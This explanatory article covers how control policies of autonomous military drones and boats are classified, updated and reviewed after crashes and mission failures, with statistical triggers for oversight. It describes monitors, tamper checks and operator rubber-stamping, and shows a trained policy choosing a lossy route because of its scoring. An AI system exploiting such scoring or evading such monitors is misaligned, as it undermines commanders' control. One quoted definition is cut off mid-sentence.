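# Changing the control policies of autonomous military systems after losses and mission failures

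## What a control policy is and which parts of it can be changed

An autonomous military system is an aircraft, boat, ground vehicle or munition whose software chooses at least some of its actions without waiting for a person. Armed forces now test and field many of them. These machines crash, get shot down, fail their missions and sometimes attack the wrong thing, and each time someone has to decide whether their behaviour should change. The remedy for a crewed aircraft is often new orders or training for the crew, but for an autonomous system it is usually a software change, which can reach every machine that runs that software.

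A control policy is the rules, settings or trained model that a system uses to choose its actions from what it senses. Engineers write it as a function, *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is everything the system has observed so far (camera images, radar returns, its position and fuel, messages from its operator), *a* is the action it takes next, and π is the policy. Some policies assign a probability to each possible action instead of selecting one. With either kind, the system's behaviour can vary while its policy stays the same. For example, an aircraft follows the same policy when it turns back with low fuel one day and flies on with full tanks the next.

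A hypothetical fleet of twelve uncrewed aircraft flies reconnaissance and strike support. The aircraft photograph ground, track vehicles and mark targets for crewed aircraft. On some flights they also carry a weapon, which they release only at a target that a human operator has selected. The fleet's planners expect to lose an aircraft on 5% of sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), or an average of 0.6 aircraft each time all twelve fly once. Because the plan allows for some losses, a loss does not by itself prove that the control policy is wrong.

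A programmer could write the fleet's response to enemy radar by hand. For example, if a tracking radar has held an aircraft for more than five seconds and the objective is more than ten kilometres away, the aircraft turns and descends. Otherwise it carries on. Anyone who can read the code can find the five-second threshold and change it to three.

The same response could instead come from a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, written θ, so that *a* = π<sub>θ</sub>(*o*). Developers have the network fly many thousands of simulated sorties and score each one, adding points for useful pictures and deducting them for a lost aircraft. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The finished model contains no explicit five-second limit that developers could edit, so to make the aircraft turn away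 sooner, they have to change the scoring or the simulated enemy and train again. The new weights may also change other behaviour unintentionally. One aircraft can combine the two methods, for instance by using a trained network to recognise vehicles and written rules to determine what happens next.

### Three categories of weapon

US policy classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

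A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that can wait in the air for a target and then destroys itself in the attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes earlier versions as largely hand-piloted until the final dive, when the munition could keep pursuing the selected target even without a data link. "Fire and forget" missiles are also semi-autonomous. People often describe this arrangement as having a human "in the loop".

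An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The operator is usually said to be "out of the loop". The Israeli Harpy drone arguably fit this definition in the early 1990s, since it could find and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Such an operator is said to be "on the loop". The directive allows their use in defending bases and crewed ships against attacks that arrive very fast or in great numbers. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can find and track targets and coordinate with one another, as having an operator on the loop.

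The Altius also shows that a weapon's category depends little on its hardware. Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, so the drone runs as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could plausibly run as an autonomous one. The step at which the drone waits for the operator's consent is part of its control policy. Removing that step would make it an autonomous weapon with the same airframe, sensors and warhead. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which mode a weapon is in. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked without an operator's control in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes.

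The phrase "specific target group" is unclear in a different way. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a general type, such as one model of tank, does not. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one. The software still has to do something, so in practice the outcome depends on the settings for how far and how long the drones may keep searching.

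Analysts disagree about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon of the newer, AI-driven kind. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U munition, in use since February 2025, is autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the V2U the closest anyone has come and says that no drone in the field yet has true end-to-end autonomy on board, although it later counts Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as full autonomy. The older Harpy only had to recognise radar emissions, whereas CSIS has in mind a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, identifies the target and chooses how to strike it.

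The official definitions may change too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026, until early September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. No updated text appears to be public.

Under the 2023 wording, the invented fleet is semi-autonomous whenever it carries weapons. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply if the aircraft carried only cameras.

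### Collaborative combat aircraft and their two layers of software

The real counterpart to the invented fleet is the US Air Force's much larger planned fleet of collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that on 17 June 2026 the service ordered two models into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. Their prototypes were called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The service wants at least 150 of the two models by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000 collaborative aircraft of various types, for strikes, reconnaissance and jamming. The price is classified, but the programme's head put it at or below a third of an F-35's, or roughly $30 million.

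The pilot gives the second aircraft basic directions, and the software works out the manoeuvres. In a November 2025 trial, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to take control of an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger.

That software comes in two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the vehicle moving safely. It includes the autopilot, and on the YFQ-42A it also handles push-button take-offs and landings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Mission autonomy chooses manoeuvres and tasks within a human's instructions and passes commands to the flight software. The difference matters when something goes wrong. Investigators traced the crash of a YFQ-42A in April 2026 to the autopilot, which comes from different companies than the mission software, according to the magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with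 Software Fix After Crash*.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard owned by the government, defines the interfaces between the layers and supplies reference code. Software companies build to it with a common development kit. The aircraft manufacturers remain responsible for integrating the two layers, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The standard is meant to let mission software from any vendor run on any aircraft that meets it. In the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026), an official says another benefit is being able to "iterate tactics and capabilities across the fleet" fast enough to stay ahead of an enemy.

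In a test flight that Anduril and Shield AI announced in February 2026, a YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a set point over the Mojave desert, where Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, took over and completed a series of tasks. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's mission software, Lattice, repeated the tasks and landed. The Aviationist's article *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) is based on accounts from the two companies, which reported success but published no measurements. Although the standard makes such a swap possible, the integration took months of joint work and many simulations, and an Anduril executive called integrating another firm's software a "significant technical endeavor".

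Changing one layer of code can also affect how another behaves, even when the two are updated separately. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a web digest of reports on the standard, presents the standard as the means of updating the "AI pilot" independently of the safety-critical flight software. However, the mission layer sets the turns, speeds and climbs that the flight layer must carry out, so a new mission policy could require combinations that the autopilot has seldom handled.

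The Air Force's purchasing terms give vendors a reason to change their software. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing over two six-month periods, and the service plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. It can buy licences from any of six approved companies over six years, and it will pay the full fee only if operators' feedback and combat performance justify it, according to the Air Force release quoted in TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. After a run of failures, the Air Force could therefore replace the whole mission policy instead of repairing it. The Pentagon has also chosen Hivemind to run swarms of its low-cost LUCAS attack drones, so a fault in shared software could affect two very different types of weapon.

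### What can be changed, from lightest to heaviest

Some changes take a mission planner a minute, and others take a development team months. The table lists them from least to most work, with examples from the invented fleet.

| Part | What it contains | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Mission limits | The area, altitude, times and permitted targets for a sortie | Stay 25 km from a known air-defence site instead of 15 km |
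| Settings | Adjustable values inside the approved software | Report a vehicle to the operator at 90% confidence instead of 80% |
| Tactics library | Stored manoeuvres and the conditions for using them | Add a low approach behind hills |
| Perception model | The trained network that turns sensor data into labels such as "truck" | Retrain it on pictures of vehicles under camouflage nets |
| Trained policy | The network that chooses manoeuvres | Retrain it against a simulated enemy with newer missiles |
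| Intended use | The job, the targets and the role of the operator | Let the aircraft select and attack targets without asking |

A new mission limit or setting is a configuration change if it stays within the range the approved software allows. For example, if the fleet's software accepts confidence thresholds from 70% to 95%, moving from 80% to 90% is a configuration change. So is choosing among tactics already in the library. A modification changes the software, the trained model or the purpose of the system, for example by adding a new tactic, retraining a network or giving the system a new intended use. Modifications can require fresh approval.

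The order reflects how much of the earlier testing still applies. Nearly all of it applies after a change of patrol area within the approved limits. Less of it applies after retraining, because the network may respond differently even in situations unrelated to the change.

The weight of a change in this sense is a poor guide to its consequences, though. Lowering the fleet's confidence threshold to 70% takes seconds but could show the operator many more wrongly labelled vehicles, while months of retraining might leave most sorties unchanged. The Altius is the extreme case, because if its consent step were a simple software switch, flipping it would seem the lightest change in the table but would have as much effect as the heaviest.

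Some of the behaviour comes from software that is not on the aircraft. CSIS argues that programs which combine sensor data, assign tasks and direct many drones at once should count as weapon systems once they can select and engage targets. Its proposal would extend the directive to any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Whether or not these programs are classed as weapon systems, they can contribute to losses. If a planning program at the invented fleet's base sends aircraft past the same missile battery every morning, rewriting the policy on board may do little to stop the losses.

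### Updates at a base and learning on board

A weapon that "learns" is more commonly updated at a base, although most people probably picture it changing as it fights. Engineers collect data from past sorties, edit the software or retrain the model, test the result and load the finished version. The policy then stays fixed for the whole flight. A system that learns on board keeps adjusting its own weights, θ, as new observations come in, so two aircraft that took off with identical software could land with different policies that no one had tested.

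Several other things resemble learning but are not learning. An aircraft that steers around a newly detected radar is applying an unchanged policy to a new observation. The YFQ-44A that switched from Hivemind to Lattice in mid-air replaced one finished policy with another. Shield AI reported that Hivemind handled "mid-mission updates" on that flight, which most likely means new instructions.

Public accounts of these weapons suggest that their software is updated between flights. General Atomics changed the YFQ-42A's software on the ground before it flew again, but that aircraft was still in testing. CSIS describes Russia as "iterating" on the V2U, which is already in use. The word suggests a series of new versions but does not show how they were produced. None of these accounts describes a weapon that keeps learning after launch, but that is weak evidence that none does, because a military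 would have good reason to keep such a feature secret.

US rules would make learning on board awkward in any case. The Congressional Research Service explains that if machine learning changes how a system operates, the system must be tested again to confirm that its safety features still work. A policy that rewrote itself during every sortie would therefore need retesting after each one. The U.S. Department of Defense also asks for proof that people can reprogram a weapon quickly when it does not behave as intended. In the invented fleet, all twelve aircraft fly the same version of the software, and engineers change it only on the ground.

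## Working out what went wrong

A report that an autonomous system "performed poorly" can mean four different outcomes. One is an accepted loss, which is a destroyed vehicle that the plan had already allowed for. In the hypothetical fleet, for example, the plan allows for losing 0.6 aircraft on average each time all twelve fly.

A mission fails when the system does not achieve what its commander sent it to do, whether or not it returns. In May 2025, more than a dozen US Navy drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Idling is a safe response, but a boat cannot carry out its mission while idle. Anduril generally responds to reports of failures by saying that failures are part of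 its approach to testing, according to The Defense Post.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The U.S. Department of Defense also counts unacceptable collateral damage, so a strike on the intended target can count if it harms too many bystanders.

A near miss is an event that would have ended in one of the other outcomes without luck or a late intervention. For example, the invented fleet's software labels a bus as a military truck, and the operator notices in time. Directive 3000.09 has no term for near misses. They are easy to ignore because nothing was lost, but they can expose the same fault as an accident, and the aircraft comes back with its records intact.

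The directive defines failure broadly, as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of possible causes includes coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. A jammed drone has therefore failed even if every part worked as designed. The definition helps decide who has to pay attention, but someone still has to find out what caused the failure.

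Under the same entry, minimising failure means that developers must reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

### Five possible causes

Investigators can use the formula *a* = π(*o*) to separate three possible causes of a failure. The observation, *o*, may have been wrong because a sensor broke or an enemy sent false signals. The policy, π, may have chosen a bad action from good observations. Or the policy may have chosen a good action, *a*, that the vehicle did not carry out because an engine or a control surface failed. A missile can also bring down an aircraft when none of the three went wrong.

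| Cause | Evidence that would identify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Losses stay near the planned rate and share no place, date, part or software version | Replace the aircraft and keep counting |
| Hardware | The vehicle did not obey a correct command, or a sensor gave false readings; faults cluster in one part or production batch | Repair the part and inspect the other vehicles |
| Fault in the policy | The same software repeats the bad action when engineers feed it the same observations in a simulator | Correct the code or setting, or retrain the model |
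| Use outside the operating envelope | The system works in the conditions that testers tried and fails in weather, terrain or tasks that they did not | Keep it out of those conditions until someone has tested it there |
| Enemy adaptation | Results worsen from a certain date although the software and missions have not changed | Change tactics or routes, or retrain against the enemy's new methods |

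The simulator test in the third row is the most direct check on a policy, but it needs a good recording of what the system observed. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, engineers also have to run the test many times, because the software may act differently on each run.

The last two causes overlap. The operating envelope includes the enemy measures for which a system was tested, so a new enemy jammer can push a system outside its envelope even in a place where it has operated before. The remedies differ because a commander can stop sending aircraft into untested weather but does not control the enemy's jamming. Enemy adaptation is a weak excuse for developers, since the directive requires enough testing to give confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures.

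The table covers only properties of the machine and its surroundings, so it leaves out human error. Human error often contributes to losses and mission failures, and changing the control policy may do nothing to reduce it.

### The crash of the YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a California desert airport owned by its maker, General Atomics. No one was injured. The same day, the company announced in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) that it had paused test flights, and said it was premature to speculate about the cause.

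The pause applied only to flights of that model. Ground testing continued. In the same week, airmen flew several sorties with the rival YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base, in an exercise the Air Force had designed for ordinary service members instead of engineers or test pilots.

General Atomics and the Air Force investigated the crash together and traced it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), which also confirms that the aircraft was a total loss. Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the change. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* reports that flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash.

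An autopilot needs correct figures for the aircraft's weight and balance point, because both affect how far the nose rises or falls when a control surface moves. If the balance point in the software is too far forward, for example, the autopilot may pull the nose up harder than necessary. Such an error is especially dangerous just after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and close to the ground. The published finding does not include the direction of the error or the source of the wrong figures.

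In the table's terms, this was a policy fault in the flight autonomy. Retraining the mission autonomy would not have fixed it. The retrained network would have commanded different climbs and turns, but the autopilot flying them would still have used the wrong values for weight and balance. Retraining might even have hidden the fault for a while if the network commanded gentler manoeuvres, and testers would then have had to check two changed layers of software instead of one.

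Outsiders have to take the diagnosis largely on trust. General Atomics was competing for a production order, which came four weeks after the aircraft flew again, and the Air Force wanted to keep the programme on schedule. Still, the diagnosis is more convincing than a general assurance because it identified a specific problem and led to a repair for it.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response showed the value of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. By that reasoning the aircraft was close to an accepted loss, but even a loss that fits within the plan can be worth investigating. This one exposed a fault that could have destroyed other aircraft.

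### Two accidents with Navy drone boats

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether it came from a person or a technical malfunction.

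Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* has a fuller account, which appears in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked the drone boat's autonomy mode. In that mode, software from the defence contractor L3Harris had to keep the drone 80 metres away from all other objects. But the drone was tied by a rope to another boat, presumably at a much shorter distance, and it sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side. After the support boat capsized, the drone turned back towards it, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered his boat between them.

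Most of this behaviour looks like a policy following its rule in a situation it was not designed for. The drone's return towards the capsized boat is harder to explain this way and could have been a separate fault. The immediate cause of the accident was human error, and the remedy suited that cause. The boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a more prominent display of their current mode. Shortening the 80-metre distance would not have stopped the dock operator from making the same mistake. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved able to control a mix of uncrewed craft.

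The second accident happened in July, during another test off California. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) concluded from the footage that the stalled boat was probably Saronic's and the other BlackSea's.

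Investigators of this collision have to explain both why one boat stalled and why the other did not avoid it. If the moving boat's sensors had detected the stalled boat, they would look for a fault in the control policy; otherwise, the fault could be in the sensors or the software that interprets their data. No public account settles either question. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. A communication fault of this kind may not lie in either product alone, so each supplier could truthfully report that its own product works.

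The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million, according to two people familiar with the matter. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The pause is weak evidence about what caused the collision, because the unit has not explained its decision and Reuters does not identify the software on either boat.

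### The HX-2 in Ukraine

The HX-2 is a loitering munition made by the German company Helsing, which disagrees with critics about how often it fails and why. Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) cites German defence ministry data on 14 evaluated deployments in Ukraine, in which the drone reached its target five times (36%). According to the data, most of the failures came from technical problems, including unstable video transmission and limits in finding targets, rather than from Russian countermeasures.

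Defence24 reports the same 36% but blames Russian jamming. Bloomberg's sources also blamed jamming, saying it cut the drones' links to their operators near the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). Bloomberg also saw a German ministry presentation from November 2025 that reported a different problem. When Ukraine's 14th Regiment tried out the HX-2 at the front, three out of four drones failed to launch, according to Kyiv Post.

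Helsing rejected the claim of frequent take-off failures. It called the frontline tests successful and said the unit involved had then asked for more than 1,000 additional drones (Helsing, 2026). It also cited hit rates at or close to 100% in military trials in Germany, the UK and Kenya. The company told Politico that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to support any reliable conclusion.

Helsing is right that 14 deployments is a small number. Five hits in 14 is compatible with a true hit rate between about 13% and 65%. But even 65% is far below the rates in the trials, so the small sample cannot explain the whole gap. Conditions at the front, or the drones sent there, probably differed from those in the trials.

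The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a weak radio and a jammed radio can produce the same broken picture on the operator's screen. Engineers could fly the drone at the same range with no jammer nearby, and record the radio signals present on missions at the front. Fixing a weak radio requires new hardware. Countering jamming might require a link that is harder to disrupt, or software that depends less on the link. The HX-2 already flies on by itself once a pilot has confirmed the target, so jamming does most harm before that point. If Helsing let the drone pick its own target whenever the link failed, jamming would matter less, but the HX-2 would become an autonomous weapon.

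A single crew can meet several of these problems in one day. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a test near Pokrovsk in March 2026, where a reporter watched the motor of an HX-2 fail to start. The drone also had trouble connecting to its ground station. It took off on a later attempt but struggled to navigate under cloud, and the crew aborted the test. On its next deployment, the crew hit a truck and credited better weather. An unreliable motor is a hardware problem, but trouble under cloud suggests a limit of the operating envelope. Helsing told DW that it was adapting the drones to conditions at the front, especially changes in Russian jamming. The unit's senior sergeant said that an earlier Helsing model had also started badly but, after improvements, had hit more than half of its targets in the area.

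More recent reports are more favourable to Helsing, though they do not include a new hit rate from the front. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who said that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. Helsing also claimed a 100% strike rate in a three-week trial in Portugal with satellite navigation jammed. Bloomberg's sources had complained of jammed links to operators, so the trial addresses only part of their criticism. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the HX-2 passed German live-fire tests in November 2026, but that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate.

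### Why the logs go missing

Even a successful strike by a one-way munition destroys its onboard log. The crew has only what the munition transmitted and what others saw, such as a reconnaissance drone's video of the truck strike. Jamming can stop the transmission shortly before the part of the flight that investigators most need to see.

Reusable aircraft return with their logs only from flights they survive. Suppose a fleet flies 60 sorties in five weeks, replacing any aircraft it loses. The plan allows for three losses, but the fleet loses nine. A new enemy missile radar tracks the aircraft during some of the sorties.

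| | Returned | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked by the new radar | 12 | 8 |
| Not tracked | 39 | 1 |

The fleet lost 40% of the aircraft that the radar tracked and 2.5% of the others. The radar would look harmless to an analyst who had only the 51 logs from returning aircraft, because the 12 tracked flights in those logs all ended safely. Statisticians call this error survivorship bias. It leads analysts to focus on faults that an aircraft can survive, such as a blurred camera, rather than the ones that bring it down.

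Guessing why missing aircraft were lost can add a second bias. From a distance, an autopilot fault like the YFQ-42A's would look much like a shootdown, yet it is natural to assume that the enemy shot down a drone that disappeared over its territory. The YFQ-42A came down near its maker's airport, so investigators presumably had the wreckage and good flight data, which wartime investigators will seldom have.

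An aircraft can send short status messages throughout its flight, but its transmissions may help the enemy find it. The military can more easily record every lost aircraft's last known position, last message and any radar signals that other aircraft detected nearby, so that lost flights are at least included in the count. The directive requires the military to collect data after initial operational testing, but it has no specific rule for vehicles that do not return.

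### A fleet that succeeds but loses too many aircraft

Suppose also that all 60 sorties achieved their aims. The aircraft transmitted their pictures as they took them, and the nine losses all happened on the way home. The fleet then has a perfect mission record and no unintended engagements, but three times the planned losses.

This fleet may not have failed in the directive's sense. The sentence on minimising failure covers unintended engagements and mission objectives, and the fleet has done well on both. Under the broader definition, whether it failed depends on whether the designers intended aircraft to return from 95% of sorties. A commander who looks only at completed missions would see no problem until the aircraft ran out. Without replacements, a fleet of twelve would have about nine aircraft left after five outings if it lost 5% of them each time, and about five if it lost 15%.

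Luck does not easily explain nine losses instead of three. Hardware would also be an unlikely cause if the lost aircraft came from different production batches and had no worn part in common. If the new radar first appeared in the third week, and the fleet lost one aircraft in the 24 sorties before then (close to the plan) and eight in the 36 sorties after, the timing would be strong evidence that the enemy had adapted.

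The scoring used in training could explain why the aircraft kept flying within the radar's reach. Suppose the developers trained the policy by awarding 10 points for useful pictures and deducting *L* points for a lost aircraft. A route close to the radar always produces useful pictures but loses the aircraft 40% of the time, for an average score of 10 − 0.4*L*. A more distant route produces useful pictures half the time and loses the aircraft 5% of the time, for an average of 5 − 0.05*L*. The close route scores higher whenever *L* is below about 14, so the policy flies close with a deduction of 10 points but not with 20.

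If the developers chose a deduction of 10 for a lost aircraft, the simulator test would show the policy repeatedly picking the close route, as they had trained it to. Whether that is a fault depends on how many pictures an aircraft is worth. The commander has to decide this, because engineers cannot find the answer in the logs. If an aircraft is worth more than the score implied, planners can keep the fleet 25 km from the radar instead of 15 km and accept fewer pictures, or the developers can raise the deduction and retrain the policy. If the pictures justify the losses, the policy can stay unchanged, but the fleet needs a new loss estimate and a larger supply of aircraft.

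## Alerts that should start a review

A trigger is a signal, fixed in advance, that requires someone to pause, review or change a system. It can alert a commander to heavy losses like the invented fleet's before the aircraft run out. Each trigger needs a threshold, an owner and a required response. For the fleet, the signal could be lost aircraft, with a threshold of three losses in 20 sorties. The owner could be the squadron's operations officer, and the required response could be a review of the lost flights within two days.

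Planners have to agree on the alert thresholds and who is responsible for them before the first loss, because afterwards there will be reasons to keep flying. There will be a plausible explanation for each missing aircraft, and without an agreed threshold, an officer will have to win the argument for a review again each time. The choice of who is responsible matters because a company competing for a production order has an interest in finding that nothing is wrong, and so does a commander who is short of aircraft.

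The alert also has to come in time. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system may keep operating, asks for evidence that a monitor detects trouble before it causes harm. A monthly count of mislabelled vehicles is too slow if the fleet could attack one of them before the next count. Srivastava also classes any signal that no one can connect to a consequence as a metric rather than a monitor.

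### Which alerts act on one event

| Kind of trigger | Example from the invented fleet | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grave event | A weapon hits a vehicle that the operator did not select | One occurrence |
| Use outside the operating envelope | A sortie over snow, where no one has tested the aircraft | One occurrence |
| Signs of tampering | The software on one aircraft differs from the approved version | One occurrence |
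| Rising loss or failure rate | Losses run well above 5% of sorties | A count |
| Inputs unlike the test data | The cameras return many pictures unlike any in the test set | A count |
| Frequent operator overrides | Operators reject far more vehicle labels than they did in testing | A count |

A single grave event, such as a wrong strike, should start a review, because the acceptable rate of such events is too low for the fleet to measure. By Srivastava's figures, it takes 299 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. At 12 sorties a week, the fleet would need almost five years to complete 2,995 trials, even if every aircraft carried a weapon on every flight.

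Flying outside the operating envelope should start a review even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger as brittleness, a rapid fall in performance when a model meets conditions outside its training data, including differences that a person would think irrelevant. In one of its example scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also warns that a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics, because developers tend to tune it to the place where they test it. The list of permitted conditions should therefore come from the test records. The fleet's planning software can check each sortie against that list before take-off, so this is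 one of the few triggers that can act before a loss.

To check for tampering, a ground crew can compute a short digital fingerprint of the software on each aircraft and compare it with that of the approved version. A single mismatch should start a review, even though it may have an innocent cause, such as an interrupted update. All twelve aircraft get their software from the same place, so an intruder who reached one could have reached the rest.

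The other three kinds of alert should start a review only after a set number of instances, because single instances are normal. Some aircraft losses are expected, cameras sometimes return odd pictures, and correcting mistakes is part of the operators' job.

Engineers can measure how unfamiliar the fleet's pictures are to the perception model. The model reduces each test picture to a list of numbers, and the engineers measure how far each list is from its nearest neighbours and set a limit that only 1% of the test pictures exceed. If the fleet is working in similar conditions, about 1% of its new pictures will exceed the limit too. If 10% do in one week, the model is handling kinds of pictures that the tests did not cover, whether or not it has made a mistake yet. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute because it can be high even when the model is wrong about something absent from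 its training data.

An increase in operator overrides can have several causes. Suppose operators rejected 4% of a model's vehicle labels in testing and now reject 12%. The model may have become worse, the enemy may have started using decoys, or the operators may have lost trust in a model that works as well as before. Reviewers need to determine which of these explains the increase, and they should start with the rejected pictures.

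A very low override rate can also be a warning. Srivastava notes that near-total approval combined with very fast decisions suggests that reviewers are rubber-stamping, and recommends planting known errors to see how many they catch. The fleet's trainers could add wrong labels to practice flights. If operators approved most of them, a month with few overrides on real sorties would be weak evidence that the model was accurate.

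### How often chance sounds the alarm

The plan allows for one loss in 20 sorties, and the proposed threshold for a review is three. If the true loss rate is exactly 5%, the chance of three or more losses in 20 sorties is still about 7.5%. (The chance of none is 36%, of one 38% and of two 19%.) Raising the threshold would reduce the number of unnecessary reviews but make it more likely that a real increase in the loss rate is missed, and lowering it would have the opposite effect.

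| Alarm after 20 sorties if losses reach | Chance of an alarm at a true rate of 5% | Chance of an alarm at a true rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 82% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 60% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 35% |

An alert threshold of three misses 40% of fleets whose losses have tripled. A threshold of two catches most such fleets but raises a false alarm for about one in four healthy fleets.

False alarms become more likely when a headquarters monitors many fleets. If each of *n* independent fleets has a chance *p* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 fleets that all lose aircraft at the planned rate, the chance is about 79%. A headquarters that looked only at the worst of the 20 would usually find a fleet with an alarming record but no fault. It can guard against this by checking whether the alarm repeats. A healthy fleet has only about a 1 in 175 chance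 of at least three losses in each of two successive batches of 20.

A trigger can be reliable without giving a good estimate of the failure rate. The HX-2's five hits in 14 deployments in Ukraine are too few to estimate its hit rate precisely. But if the drone really hit 90% of the time, which is less than Helsing reported from trials, nine or more failures would occur by chance in only about one in 800,000 sets of 14 deployments. That is ample reason for a review to find out why the drone failed so often.

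### Wald's sequential test

A rule that counts losses in batches of 20 is too slow if the first three aircraft all disappear, because a review would still have to wait for 17 more sorties. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with a test that updates after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The fleet's planners first choose two loss rates to tell apart, such as the planned 5% and an unacceptable 15%. After each sortie they ask how much more likely the result was at 15% than at 5%. A loss is three times as likely (0.15 ÷ 0.05). A safe return is slightly less likely (0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.89). Multiplying these ratios together gives the weight of the evidence so far. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the planners can keep a running score that starts at zero:

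score = 1.10 × losses − 0.11 × safe returns

They also choose how often they can tolerate each error. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of an alarm when the true rate is 5%, and a 10% chance of clearing the fleet when the true rate is 15%. Wald's upper limit is then the natural logarithm of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, which is 2.89, and the lower limit is the natural logarithm of 0.10 ÷ 0.95, which is −2.25. The alarm sounds if the running total reaches 2.89. If it falls to −2.25, the planners conclude that losses are close to plan and start a new test. They keep counting while the total is between the two limits.

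Three losses within the first six sorties trigger an alarm, because the score is then at least 3 × 1.10 − 3 × 0.11, or about 2.96. If the third loss comes on the seventh sortie, the score is 2.85 and the test continues. A fourth loss by the 17th sortie would then trigger the alarm. A fleet with no losses reaches the lower limit after 21 sorties.

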